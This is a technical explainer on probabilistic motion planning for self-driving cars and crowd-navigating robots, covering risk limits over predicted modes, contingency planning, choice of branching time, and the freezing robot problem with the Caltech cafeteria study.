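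In a test in the driving simulator CARLA, a self-driving car came up behind a cyclist who was riding erratically on the pavement and might stay there, move onto the road, or cut across it to turn left. With probability-dependent regions, the car kept its distance while the cyclist's intention was unclear, then accelerated to overtake once the cyclist settled on the pavement.

When the planner gave all three modes equally large regions, the ego vehicle slowed to the cyclist's speed and never overtook, even after the cyclist was clearly staying on the pavement. When it planned for only the most likely mode and the cyclist entered the road, the ego vehicle had to brake and swerve in an emergency. The comparison covers one street and one run per case, but it isolates the effect of probabilities well because only the planner's use of the predictions differed.

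The rule failed when Benciolini and colleagues replaced the three modes with nine, adding variants that differed only in speed or in how quickly the cyclist changed position. With the probability split among nine modes, even the most likely one had only about 0.2. In the version with different speeds, six of the nine predicted paths lay partly in the ego vehicle's lane, but the vehicle hardly slowed down because each of the six was too improbable to produce a meaningful safety region.

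A true weighted limit avoids this problem because it adds the probabilities of all the modes that a plan would collide with. But a shortcut such as dropping every mode below 1% can reintroduce the error. If a predictor splits a manoeuvre with a 5% probability into six near-copies, each falls below the threshold and the planner ignores the whole manoeuvre. A planner that drops modes therefore has to limit their combined probability.

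### Why planners still limit each mode separately

Some recent planners that have mode probabilities still leave them out of the collision constraint. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) requires the same level of safety at each time step under every mode, which, as shown above, also guarantees that level overall. The probabilities appear only in the cost, where they determine how much each mode counts towards smooth driving and staying on course. An unlikely mode therefore has as much influence as any other on which plans are allowed, even though it barely affects the choice among them.

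After a shared first step, this planner has a separate plan for each mode, so its per-mode limit restricts it less than the same limit would restrict a single plan.

The per-mode limit also protects against wrong probabilities. If the risk is at most $\varepsilon$ within every mode, the total risk is at most $\varepsilon$ whatever the true mode probabilities are. No looser limit guarantees this, because any one mode might be certain. Using the per-mode limit therefore means not trusting the estimated probabilities at all. That is easier to defend if the estimates are often uninformative, as Wu and colleagues found, but it means preparing for a mode with an estimated probability of 0.001 as though it might be certain.

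Computation is another reason. In an example in *SHIELD* (2026), three vehicles with two modes each already produce 312 collision constraints over a 14-step horizon. Choosing the best risk budget at the same time adds more unknowns to a problem the car must solve several times a second.

A planner can also use the probabilities without any hard limit. In *Future-Oriented Navigation* (2025), a planner for mobile robots includes collision avoidance in its objective function and weights the penalty for each mode by its probability. Predictions then cannot leave the planner without a plan, but they cannot strictly forbid a dangerous one either. In Manas and Paschke's simulations, the version without hard distance constraints was the one that collided.

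### When the spread matters more than the weights

Shah and colleagues tested their planner on nuPlan, a benchmark that replays recorded scenes with simulated vehicles that react to the ego vehicle. They compared two predictors, Trajectron++ and HAICU, a version of Trajectron++ that also uses the perception software's uncertainty about each object's type. With an eight-second horizon, the planner covered 68% of the human driver's distance using HAICU and 43% using Trajectron++, which spread its predictions much more widely. The collision constraint ignored mode probabilities in both cases, so the difference must come largely from where the modes lay and how far they spread.

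They then multiplied the variance of HAICU's predictions by factors between 0.25 and 5. The overall driving score was highest, at 0.77, with a third of the original variance, and fell to 0.64 with five times the original. Correcting exaggerated uncertainty within the modes can therefore make a planner less cautious, even if it doesn't use the modes' probabilities. For Trajectron++, the same scaling produced no clear pattern in most measures.

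A limit on computed risk can also fail in the opposite direction. Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, simulated a small robot driving down a corridor among pedestrians. When they exaggerated uncertainty about the pedestrians' movements but understated uncertainty about the robot's position, the robot became slow and cautious. In the densest crowd, it reached its goal in 95% of runs. When they exaggerated both uncertainties, it sped up and succeeded in only 67%.

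A prediction spread over a large area gives only a small probability to any one spot, so the computed risk of driving through that spot falls even though the prediction has become less certain. Serfling and colleagues call this probability dilution. Safety regions that must contain a fixed share of the possible positions avoid this problem because they grow with the uncertainty. The weighted limit can fail in more ways because it depends on good estimates of both the mode probabilities and the spread within each mode.

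### Counting the same collision at every step

A plan covers many time steps, so a designer has to decide whether to limit the risk at each step or over the whole plan. Aoude and colleagues mainly limit it at each step, which gives only a loose idea of the overall risk. If each of thirty steps carries a 1% risk, the risk of the whole plan may be anything from 1% to 30%, depending on how much the risks at different steps overlap.

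To guarantee a limit for the whole plan, designers often use Boole's inequality, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities:

$$P(\text{collision at any step}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} P(\text{collision at step } t)$$

The sum can be far too high because it counts a single conflict at every step it lasts. If the ego vehicle in the crossing example holds its speed and the other car makes the fast turn, both are in the conflict zone from 2.0 to 3.0 seconds. With steps of a tenth of a second, the planner adds the same 6% ten times and gets 60%.

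*Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023) gives the exact calculation of collision risk, which multiplies the probabilities of staying safe at each step, given that the car has been safe until then. This counts each collision only once, but the conditional probabilities are harder to compute than separate risks for each step.

Dividing the risk budget evenly over steps and obstacles is much simpler, but Aoude and colleagues judge it too conservative for most practical situations. Much of the budget can go unused. Ren, Ahn and Kamgarpour allowed a 5% risk and checked their plans against 100,000 new predictions for each scene. Their least cautious planner broke the constraints in 0.045% of cases in one scene and 0.33% in the other.

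The shape of the safety region can also waste some of the budget. Shah and colleagues keep the ego vehicle out of an ellipse that contains a chosen share of the other vehicle's possible positions, enlarged by the size of the vehicles. A smaller region would give the same guarantee, although they describe theirs as the smallest that does. An ellipse that contains 95% of the positions extends 2.45 standard deviations from the centre. Half of the positions outside it are on the side farther from the ego vehicle, where they pose no danger. A margin of 1.64 standard deviations on the near side is enough to keep the risk below 5%.

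*Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (Börve, Murgovski and Laine, 2025) compares several of these limits. Two articulated lorries approach an unregulated crossing at 20 km/h, each 15 metres away from it. The human driver of one lorry repeatedly chooses between braking and holding speed, with even odds at the start. The planner for the other lorry prepares a response to every sequence of choices. It is meant to cross first, and the limit on the probability of breaking a 0.6-metre safety distance is 5%.

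| Limit | Crossed first | Broke the safety distance |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible sequence must be safe | 0% | 0% |
| Limit at each time step, weighted by probability | 50.0% | 4.9% |
| Limit on the sum over all steps, weighted by probability | 47.6% | 1.7% |
| Limit at each choice, given the choices so far | 0% | 0% |

The figures come from 10,000 simulated runs. The planner that ignored probabilities never crossed first, although it could respond differently to each choice the human made. The planner that limited the sum over all steps averaged 0.05 violations per run, almost exactly its budget. But they were concentrated in 1.7% of the runs, about three in each, which is the double counting described above.

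The limit in the last row does use probabilities, but it applies to each choice separately. If a driver has even odds of holding speed at each of three choices, the probability of holding speed at all three is only 12.5%. The planner uses 50% each time, so a sequence's low combined probability never makes its risk acceptable.

The differences were smaller in a second test, where a lorry had to change lanes in dense traffic and the planner updated its plan as it went. The planner that ignored probabilities completed 69 of 100 lane changes, while the planners with the same three weighted limits completed between 77 and 81. None collided. With so few runs, chance could explain much of the gap.

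### When an unlikely mode is grave

Both limits count every collision equally, whether it is a scrape in slow traffic or a head-on crash. To tell them apart, the planner can include the expected severity $h_k(\tau)$ of a collision in mode $k$:

$$H(\tau) = \sum_{k} \pi_k \, r_k(\tau) \, h_k(\tau)$$

Mustafa and colleagues rank their fallback manoeuvres by the product of probability and severity. Ranking this way can change the order of plans considerably. The energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, so a crash at 50 km/h releases 25 times as much energy as one at 10 km/h. If severity is proportional to energy, a 1% chance of the faster crash counts as much as a 25% chance of the slower one.

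A planner that adds up collision probabilities without weighing severity can accept a small chance of a grave crash. Aoude and colleagues show this in a simulated room with four obstacles, where another vehicle could take any of six routes. At the start, all six were about equally likely, and one would lead to a head-on collision if the ego vehicle took its shortest path. With collision risk limited to 20% per step, the planner chose that path because the risk was about one in six, which was under the limit. The other vehicle then took a different route. With a limit of 0.1%, the ego vehicle waited behind an obstacle until the other vehicle had passed.

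Including severity makes the head-on crash count for more, but the result is still an average. A 0.1% chance of a crash with severity 100 adds as much to it as a 10% chance of a crash with severity 1. A designer who considers one of these worse than the other needs a separate limit for the worst outcomes, such as a per-mode limit that applies only to modes where a crash would be severe.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages only the worst outcomes, for example the worst 5%. A disastrous mode with a probability of 0.1% makes up 2% of those outcomes, so it is harder to overlook. Ren, Ahn and Kamgarpour apply CVaR within each mode. In their first scene, it cut the rate of violations from 0.045% to 0.015%, but the car made somewhat less progress. The average depth of a violation, their measure of severity, fell only from 4.5 to 4.0 centimetres. Depth does not reflect speed or likely injury.

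### How low the limit has to be

Using probabilities does not make the planner less cautious in the original crossing example. If the ego vehicle holds its speed, it would collide with a car making the fast turn, so the total risk is 6%. If it slows down and enters at 3.4 seconds, it would collide with a car making the slow turn, and the risk is 4%. A weighted limit of 1% forbids both plans, so the ego vehicle still has to stop.

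If the fast turn had a probability of only 0.5%, the weighted limit would allow the ego vehicle to hold its speed. But a 1 in 200 risk of collision is far too high for a situation that a car meets regularly. A car that faced ten such situations a day would collide about once every 20 days, whereas most human drivers go years without a crash. The 4.9% in the lorry simulation would be even worse.

To have only one collision in ten years at the same rate, the car would need a limit of 1 in 36,500, or about 0.003%. The planner could then ignore a mode only if its probability was below that limit, and checking such a low estimate would take tens of thousands of comparable recordings. For the original fast turn, which had a probability of 6%, the weighted limit would reduce the margin only from 4.0 to 3.3 standard deviations. A low probability alone therefore cannot justify ignoring most of the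 unlikely modes a predictor lists.

Very strict risk limits can slow a vehicle and do not always prevent collisions, because a stopped vehicle can still be hit. At a simulated junction, Aoude and colleagues reduced the allowed risk per step from 50% to 0.1%. The share of safe crossings rose from 92% to 100%, and the average crossing time rose from 11.5 to 12.8 seconds. In the room with four obstacles, however, there were two collisions with a limit of 10% and four with a limit of 1%. Many of the collisions there happened because the planner found no acceptable path and stopped where the other vehicle could hit it. Each figure comes from a single long run, so this increase in collisions may be due to chance.

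The estimate of one collision every 20 days assumes that the ego vehicle follows its plan without reacting to the other car, but in reality it continuously tracks that car. At 10 m/s, the ego vehicle needs 8.3 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s². Starting 20 metres from the conflict zone, it can therefore hold its speed for more than a second and still stop in time if the other car begins to turn. This is safe because the ego vehicle can brake later, and it would be equally safe if the turn had a probability of 0.5.

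## What is lost when the planner ignores what it will soon learn

A single plan cannot include the option of braking later if the other car turns, because it fixes the ego vehicle's position at every moment of the planning horizon before the other driver has done anything. This amounts to assuming that the ego vehicle will never learn which predicted trajectory the other car is following. But a driver who turns has to start moving across the road before reaching the conflict zone, so the ego vehicle can see the turn begin.

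Replanning solves only part of the problem, because the planner still chooses each first step as though the stop were certain. If the car in the crossing example brakes at 2.5 m/s² for one second, it slows to 7.5 m/s. Suppose the predictor then drops the fast turn but keeps the slow one. A car that had kept its speed could leave the zone at 3.0 seconds, just before the slow turn begins. The car that braked can accelerate back to 10 m/s at 2 m/s², but it would leave at 3.28 seconds, 0.08 seconds too late. Unless it exceeds its original speed, it has to wait until 6.0 seconds.

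### One continuation for each future

Contingency planning lets the plan depend on what the car will learn. For one other vehicle with $K$ modes, the planner computes $K$ trajectories, $\tau^1$ to $\tau^K$, which coincide until the branching time $t_b$:

$$\min_{\tau^1,\dots,\tau^K}\ J_{\text{shared}}(\tau_{0:t_b}) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, J_k(\tau^k_{t_b:T})$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \tau^k \in F_0 \cap F_k \ \text{ for every } k, \qquad \tau^1_t = \dots = \tau^K_t = \tau_t \ \text{ for } t \le t_b$$

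As before, $F_0$ contains the trajectories that the road and the car allow, and $F_k$ contains those that keep the safety distance from mode $k$. Each trajectory here has to lie in only one of the sets $F_1$ to $F_K$, the one for its own mode, whereas a single plan has to lie in all of them.

Control engineers call the equality condition non-anticipativity. Without it, the planner could give each mode its own first command, and there would be no basis for choosing which one to carry out. Because the car replans before the shared stretch ends, it never commits to a continuation in advance.

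As in Shah and colleagues' planner, the probabilities appear only in the cost function, so the shared stretch of the plan must leave room to respond safely even to an unlikely turn. Zheng and colleagues argue that while a driver's behaviour remains uncertain, the planner needs to prepare for every outcome, however unlikely. Contingency planning can therefore make the car less cautious even when the predictor's probabilities are poor.

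In the crossing example, the ego vehicle could hold its speed for a shared stretch of one second. If the other car yields or turns slowly, the ego vehicle keeps going and enters the zone at 2.0 seconds. If the other car turns fast, the ego vehicle brakes to a stop at the edge of the zone and enters at 3.4 seconds. The average entry time is $0.94 \times 2.0 + 0.06 \times 3.4 \approx 2.1$ seconds, compared with 6.0 for the single plan. By the branching time, the ego vehicle only has to determine whether the fast turn is happening, because it responds the same way to the other two modes.

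### Why the best contingency plan is never worse

Let $\tau$ be any single plan that is safe in every mode, and make $K$ copies of it, one for each mode. The copies are identical, so they agree up to the branching time. Each copy is safe in its own mode because $\tau$ is safe in all of them. Together they form a valid contingency plan with identical branches, and its cost is

$$J_{\text{shared}}(\tau_{0:t_b}) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, J_k(\tau_{t_b:T})$$

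This is the expected cost of $\tau$ itself, so the contingency planner can choose any plan that the single-plan planner can, at the same cost, and it also has other options. Its best plan therefore cannot cost more than the single-plan planner's best, and a contingency plan exists whenever a single plan does.

The same argument applies to the branching time. A plan whose branches separate after two seconds is also allowed when branches can separate after one second, so the best plan with the earlier branching time scores at least as well on the planner's objective. If the branching time is the end of the horizon, the branches never separate, and the planner produces a single plan for all modes.

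The proof requires both planners to use the same modes, costs and constraints, and the solver to find the best plan. More importantly, it compares calculated costs, which are based on the assumption that the car will know the true mode by the branching time. If it does not, a contingency plan can have a lower calculated cost than a single plan and still lead to a worse drive or a collision.

### How long the car can wait

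A car that travels at speed $v$ and starts at distance $d$ from the conflict zone has $d - vt$ metres left after coasting at constant speed for $t$ seconds. To stop at the edge, it then has to brake at

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2(d - vt)}$$

For the crossing example, with $v = 10$ m/s and $d = 20$ metres, this gives:

| Time spent coasting | Distance left | Braking needed to stop at the edge |
|---|---|---|
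| 0 s | 20 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 15 m | 3.3 m/s² |
| 0.75 s | 12.5 m | 4 m/s² |
| 1.0 s | 10 m | 5 m/s² |
| 1.17 s | 8.3 m | 6 m/s² |

With a braking limit of 6 m/s², the longest safe coast is about 1.17 seconds. If the designers reserve braking that hard for emergencies and set the limit at 4 m/s², it is 0.75 seconds. Any delay between the other car's first movement and the ego vehicle's braking uses up part of this time. If the ego vehicle learns during that time that the fast turn is not happening, stopping early would have been unnecessary. Otherwise, it has to brake harder than if it had started at once.

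Whether coasting first is worthwhile depends on how often the car then has to stop. Engineers often measure discomfort by adding up squared acceleration over time. For a stop from speed $v$ at constant braking $a$, this gives $a^2 \times v/a = av$. Stopping early produces 25 units of discomfort every time, and stopping after one second of coasting produces 50. Coasting first is therefore more comfortable on average if the car ends up stopping in fewer than half of such encounters. Those stops include the ones the car makes because it cannot tell in time that the other driver is waiting.

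### From alternative paths to trees

Hardy and Campbell put this idea into a path planner for road vehicles in 2013. Their planner optimises several smooth paths together and limits the probability of a collision. To run in real time, it replaces the exact probability with an upper bound that is quick to compute. The bound also had to be accurate, because a loose one would forbid ordinary manoeuvres such as passing a vehicle in the next lane.

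A path still needs a separate controller to follow it. Alsterda and Gerdes (2021) combined planning and control in *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Linear Time-Varying Systems*. Their controller computes a nominal trajectory, which ignores a possible hazard, and a contingency trajectory, which avoids it. The two need to share only their first command, rather than a longer stretch.

They illustrate the effect with a point that moves towards a hurdle $N = 10$ steps away. The hurdle lies low but may spring up to a height of 1. The point can climb by any amount at each step, and the cost is the sum of the squared climbs. A single plan that assumes the worst spreads the climb evenly, so the first climb is $1/N = 0.1$. If the contingency trajectory has weight $P$ in the cost and the nominal one has weight $1 - P$, the first climb is

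$$u_0 = \frac{P}{P + N - 1}$$

With $P = 0.25$, the first climb is 0.027, about a quarter of the single plan's. With $P = 1$, the two controllers behave identically. With $P = 0$, the point does not climb until the hurdle moves, although a safe contingency trajectory always exists. The weight $P$ therefore determines how much the controller prepares for the hazard, but not whether it can avoid it.

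When Alsterda and Gerdes simulated many runs in which the hurdle had a 10% chance of springing up at each step, a weight of about 0.25 gave the lowest average cost. Even a weight of 0 did better than the single plan unless the probability of the hurdle springing up exceeded 84%. The climbs in this example have no upper limit, so the point can always make up for a late start. A car may start too late to recover because its steering and braking are limited, so its contingency trajectory has to respect those limits.

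They also tested the controller on a two-tonne research car travelling at 12 m/s past a row of parked cars. One parked car had a door that might open one metre into the lane, at 2 m/s. With $P = 0.25$, the research car moved about 11 centimetres away from the parked cars before the door opened, then steered round it. With $P = 0$, it stayed on its path until the door began to move and then had to steer as fast as the controller allowed. The controller received the door's position in advance, so the test does not show that a car could recognise such a hazard itself.

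The door's speed matters as much as its width. The door takes half a second to open fully, and the controller uses that time to respond. Alsterda and Gerdes point out that if the door could open instantly, the car could stay safe only by avoiding the whole area the door might cover. A contingency plan would then have no advantage over a single plan.

*Interactive multi-modal motion planning with Branch Model Predictive Control*, by Chen, Rosolia and colleagues (2021), extended the method to drivers who may change their behaviour more than once. The planner assumes that the other driver chooses from a small set of behaviours, such as keeping speed, slowing down or changing lane, and can choose again after a fixed number of steps. It predicts where each choice would lead, which gives a tree of possible futures. It then computes a matching tree of trajectories for its own car, with a separate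 response on every branch.

In a simulation, the ego vehicle tried to overtake another car that might move into its lane. The ego vehicle edged forward, which lowered the predicted probability of that lane change. After about 2.5 seconds the probability was very low, and the ego vehicle overtook. A planner that used a single trajectory to avoid every possible movement of the other car stayed behind it.

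Chen and colleagues could also make the branching planner more cautious by having it minimise conditional value at risk, the average of the worst outcomes. The planner overtook when it averaged the worst 90% of outcomes, but when it averaged only the worst 10%, it stayed behind despite branching, much like the single plan. Averaging the worst 10% can multiply the weight of a bad branch by up to ten, so a lane change with a probability of 10% can count as certain.

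The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from branching, because the single-plan controller did not account for how the ego vehicle's movements affected the predicted probabilities. The results come from individual runs, so they illustrate the behaviour but don't measure how often it occurs.

### Choosing the branching time

The earlier the branches separate, the more freedom the planner has, but the less time the car has to learn which mode is true. In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) calculate how long learning could take. The car updates its belief about the other driver's intention with each measurement. For each possible intention, they search for the behaviour that would keep the car uncertain for longest, excluding actions too implausible for a driver with that intention. They set the branching time to the longest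 of these delays. In their simulations, a shorter time chosen by rule of thumb led to collisions when the car's initial belief was uniform or wrong.

The result depends on how confident the planner must be before it counts something as known. Bajcsy and colleagues require 90% confidence, and Zheng and colleagues mention 95% as an illustration. In the crossing example, before the car has learned anything, the predictor already gives a 94% probability that the fast turn will not happen, so a planner with a 90% threshold could ignore that turn from the start.

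Suppose the car takes a measurement every tenth of a second, and each result is twice as likely if the driver is not turning fast as if they are. Each measurement then halves the odds of a fast turn. After one second, the probability has fallen from 6% to about 1 in 16,000. To reach the stricter limit of 1 in 36,500 calculated earlier, the car needs 12 measurements, or 1.2 seconds, which is slightly longer than it can safely coast. If each result were three times as likely instead of twice, 0.8 seconds would be enough. Real measurements share errors, so they provide less information than this calculation assumes.

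Other methods choose the branching time from the predictions or the geometry. In their review, Zheng and colleagues describe several:

- A planner called MARC compares the ego trajectories suited to different modes and branches at the latest time at which they are still close together.
- Bouzidi and colleagues wait until the predicted positions for different modes overlap little enough for the car to tell them apart.
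- In later work from 2025, Bouzidi and colleagues calculate the last moment at which a safe response to every mode still exists. In the crossing example, this is the 1.17 seconds from the table.
- Elango and colleagues (2025) let the optimiser choose the branching time together with the trajectory, so that it can delay the decision when waiting is cheap.

The methods that compare trajectories or predictions are quick, but they need well-chosen thresholds. Calculating the last moment at which the car can safely decide gives it a deadline, but the other driver's intention may still be unclear by then.

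If the intention stays unclear, the ego vehicle plans again and still has to prepare for every mode. How soon it must brake depends on the branching time. If the planner always sets this to one second from the present, the ego vehicle must be able to coast for another second and still stop, so with a braking limit of 6 m/s² it has to start slowing after only 0.17 seconds. If the planner always allows a tenth of a second, the ego vehicle can hold its speed for 1.07 seconds. The shorter branching time avoids more needless braking, but it leaves almost no margin if the ego vehicle takes longer to recognise a turn.

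Mustafa and colleagues address this problem by updating the probability of each intention with new measurements, instead of relying only on the initial forecast. Their planner also limits risk, so it does not have to treat the most likely intention as certain when the branches separate.

### The price of more branches

If each of $J$ other vehicles can choose among $m$ behaviours at each of $B$ branching points, the tree has $m^{JB}$ final branches. Chen and colleagues used one other vehicle with three behaviours and two branching points, which gives nine final branches. Three such vehicles would give 729. They left traffic with several other vehicles to future work because of this growth.

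The planner can keep the tree small by branching only once, clustering similar predictions, as Hardy and Campbell do, or removing unlikely branches. But a plan that branches only once cannot account for a driver who changes their mind. Clustering again requires one trajectory to suit several futures, and removing a branch leaves the car without a plan for that future.

Solving times vary greatly between planners. Alsterda and Gerdes's controller, which plans two trajectories and controls only steering, takes less than 20 milliseconds. Chen and colleagues report less than 100 milliseconds for their nine-branch tree. In Ren and colleagues' simulations, the contingency planner's slowest step in each run averaged 14.1 seconds at the T-junction and 6.8 seconds at the star-shaped junction. A real car would have needed a new plan every half second.

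Branching caused only part of those long times. Ren and colleagues' planner that computed a single trajectory with moderate margins also took 3.1 and 4.7 seconds, because both planners represented vehicles as polygons and had to compute which side of each polygon to pass. Branching multiplied the time by 4.6 at one junction and by 1.5 at the other.

Newer solvers split the tree into smaller problems and solve them in parallel. Zheng and colleagues report that these planners now run in tens of milliseconds, including on real vehicles, in dense traffic where some road users are hidden from view. A faster solver can handle a larger tree, but the number of branches still grows exponentially with the number of vehicles and decisions.

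### Whether a plan will exist at the next step

Because the branches share their first stretch, the next command suits every mode, but once they separate, they may require different actions. If the car still does not know the true mode in the next cycle, it needs a new command that suits all of them, and one may not exist. Ren and colleagues therefore could not prove that their contingency planner would always keep finding a plan.

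In simulation, it nevertheless ran out of valid plans slightly less often than the planner with a single trajectory and moderate margins. It reached the goal in 97% of trials at the T-junction and 95% at the star-shaped junction, compared with 93% and 92% for the single-trajectory planner. Its successful trials were also shorter on average, by 0.26 and 0.10 seconds respectively. With only 100 trials per junction, the differences in success rate could be due to chance.

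The shared stretch lasted only one half-second step, and the planner gave every trajectory the same weight, however likely its modes were. When the planner failed, the ego vehicle had usually driven aggressively in the first few steps and then could not find a safe way to continue. Branching early created this danger because each plan relied on knowledge the car did not yet have in the next cycle.

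One remedy is to require every branch to end in a state from which the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still outside the conflict zone. According to Zheng and colleagues, this can guarantee a valid plan in later cycles if the predictions and the model of the car are accurate enough. In the crossing example, the car has a safe option in every mode as long as it can still stop before the zone. Merging is harder because the car may end up either ahead of another vehicle or behind it. Zheng and colleagues describe a 2025 planner by Geurts and colleagues that uses a separate set of safe final states for each outcome.

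In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, by Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), the planner optimises the trajectory for the expected future, but accepts each part only if a safe fallback exists from its end. The fallback has to avoid every position that other road users could reach while following traffic rules. If the planner finds no acceptable new trajectory, the car uses the previous cycle's fallback, as with the fail-safe manoeuvres described earlier. A car that starts with a safe fallback therefore has one in every cycle, provided that the calculation of reachable positions leaves nothing out.

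*Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 paper, plans for vehicles that the sensors cannot see at a crossroads where buildings and other vehicles block the view. It pairs two trajectories, one for exploring the scene and one to fall back on. A hidden vehicle may not exist, just as an unlikely predicted trajectory may not happen, and in both cases the car will soon find out.

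Nyberg and colleagues tested their planner on a simulated road with a crest that reduces the visible distance from 50 metres to 15. The ego vehicle has a target speed of 15 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds. To stop within 15 metres, it must keep its speed $v$ low enough that $0.2v + v^2/10 \le 15$, which means at most about 11.3 m/s.

A version that ignored hidden vehicles stayed close to its target speed and could not stop in time for a stationary car behind the crest. A second version added a safety check after planning. It drove normally for two seconds and then braked hard, whether or not a car was behind the crest. If the road was clear, it accelerated sharply until the check intervened again. The full planner also considered the fallback at later points along its trajectory, so it slowed smoothly before the crest and could still stop if a car appeared.

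Even with a contingency plan, the car therefore has to slow down whenever it cannot learn enough in time. The test covered one lane and assumed the sensors detected every visible vehicle perfectly. The planner also optimised for only one expected future. Nyberg and colleagues leave optimising for several futures, weighted by their probabilities, to later work.

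## The freezing robot problem and drivers who react

A contingency plan covers several things another driver might do, such as turning, yielding or driving on, but it is usually made as if each would happen the same way whether the self-driving car waits, creeps forward or keeps its speed. Real drivers respond to the vehicles around them, as pedestrians respond to each other. Roboticists first studied the effects of ignoring these responses in small robots moving through crowds.

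### Why a robot can freeze even with perfect predictions

*Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described the freezing robot problem, in which the surroundings become so complex that the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) adds that a safe path typically exists. According to *Frozone* (2020), a frozen robot may oscillate indefinitely instead of standing still.

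One explanation is that predictions of where people will be, like those for cars, spread out over time. If a person's velocity is uncertain by 0.3 m/s in each direction, their position four seconds ahead is uncertain by 1.2 metres. A planner that keeps two standard deviations away must avoid a circle almost five metres across, and a few of these circles can block a room.

Many researchers therefore tried to make predictions more precise. Some built better models of how individuals walk. Others kept the predicted uncertainty artificially small, because the robot would soon replan with new measurements anyway. Trautman agrees that this helps in sparse crowds, but argues that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everyone will walk.

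Let $z$ be the paths that all the people take, and let $c(f, z)$ be the cost to the robot of path $f$, consisting of its length plus penalties for collisions. A robot that knew $z$ in advance could choose the cheapest path. A real robot has to follow some policy $\pi$, which chooses each step from what the robot has seen so far. If the people's paths do not depend on the robot, then

$$\min_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_z\big[c(\pi(z), z)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\min_{f} c(f, z)\Big]$$

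The left side is the lowest average cost that any policy can achieve, and the right side is the average cost with perfect foresight, which can only help because it lets the robot choose the best path for each possible future. Better predictions can lower the left side toward the right side, but not below it. In a dense crowd, even the right side is high because people's paths fill the floor. Like an extra mode, another person with a fixed path can close off routes but never open one.

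Trautman concludes that the cost grows without limit as the crowd grows. This is slightly too strong, since a robot that can wait for the crowd to leave has a cost no higher than that of waiting. But the inequality holds, and it also applies to contingency planning, because $\pi$ can depend on everything the robot observes. Getting below the bound requires dropping the assumption that people ignore the robot.

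Suppose a row of people walks side by side down a corridor towards a robot 50 centimetres wide, with 30 centimetres between neighbours. A planner that predicts their paths perfectly will find no gap wide enough for the robot. In a wide hall the robot would have to go round the whole row, and in the corridor it has no path. But if two neighbours each move 15 centimetres aside, the gap grows to 60 centimetres and the robot can pass. Trautman shows recorded pedestrians in a close group spreading out to make room in this way once they noticed someone coming towards them.

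### The cafeteria study

Trautman's remedy was to model the robot as one more member of the crowd. His method, interacting Gaussian processes, starts with a separate prediction for each person and for the robot. It then multiplies these predictions by a factor that makes close encounters unlikely:

$$p(f^R, f^1, \dots, f^n \mid z_{1:t}) = \frac{1}{Z} \prod_{i<j} \prod_{\tau} \left(1 - \alpha\, e^{-d_{ij}(\tau)^2 / 2h^2}\right) \prod_{i} p(f^i \mid z_{1:t})$$

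Here $f^R$ is the robot's path, $f^1$ to $f^n$ are the people's paths, and $z_{1:t}$ contains the measurements so far. The distance between any two agents, $i$ and $j$, at time $\tau$ is $d_{ij}(\tau)$, $h$ sets how much space they keep, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly they avoid each other. $Z$ scales the total probability to 1. In the most probable combination of paths, the robot and the people usually each give way a little. The robot takes the first step of its path and then repeats the calculation. If someone keeps approaching without giving way, the new measurements outweigh the expectation that they would, and the robot goes around them.

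Trautman tested this at lunchtime in a Caltech dining hall. A wheeled robot had to cross six metres of floor between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain at no more than 0.3 m/s. Overhead cameras tracked the people, and the main planners considered the five most likely to collide with the robot. Trautman, Ma and colleagues report in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* that people barely noticed the first version of the robot, so they built it up to roughly the shape of a human torso and gave it a sun hat and a tablet for a face.

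They attempted about 800 runs over three months and collected data on 488. Crowd density reached one person per square metre, which put people almost shoulder to shoulder as they moved constantly around the robot. An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of a person or wall and neither side seemed to be avoiding a collision. Trautman counted these runs as unsafe, so the figures below mostly reflect collisions the operator expected.

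| Planner | Predictions | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative | Several possible goals per person, no reaction to the robot | 80 of 126 (63%) |
| Cooperative, simple | One goal per person, mutual avoidance | 25 of 89 (28%) |
| Cooperative, full | Several possible goals per person, mutual avoidance | 21 of 108 (19%) |

Although the simple cooperative planner made cruder predictions of where each person was going, it did better than the noncooperative one. This supports Trautman's claim that cooperation matters more than precision.

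The totals exaggerate the benefit because the noncooperative planner faced dense crowds in a larger share of its runs. If the full cooperative planner had faced the same mix of crowd densities and kept its failure rate at each density, about 32% of its runs would have been unsafe. Modelling cooperation would then have halved the rate of unsafe runs instead of cutting it by more than two thirds. Above 0.8 people per square metre, all three planners usually failed. Trautman also operated the emergency stop and knew which planner was running.

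The noncooperative planner looked for routes on which nobody had to make room. This often led the robot to creep along the walls, where it could not steer precisely enough. When the crowd happened to leave an opening, the robot crossed in a reasonable time.

A fourth planner, used in 80 of the runs, drove straight ahead at the highest speed it judged safe, looking only half a second ahead. In dense crowds it literally froze, hardly moving until people had left, and it completed no run at an average density above 0.55 people per square metre. In the remaining 85 runs, people steered the robot by remote control and never needed an emergency stop. At most densities, the full cooperative planner crossed almost as quickly as the human operators did.

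### From a dining hall to a merge

*Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory* (Trautman and Patel, 2020) lists several later studies that reproduced the problem with pedestrians. The inequality above does not depend on speed or vehicle type, so it also applies to cars. The failure rates do not apply to cars, because a moving car cannot stop almost instantly as the dining hall robot could, and drivers in a lane make room mostly by changing speed rather than by stepping aside as pedestrians do. Traffic rules also settle many encounters that people in a dining hall have to negotiate.

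Drivers have to negotiate more with one another when merging into dense traffic. Trautman and Patel suggest that developers of self-driving cars paid little attention to how cars adjust to one another until they began working on merges and intersections.

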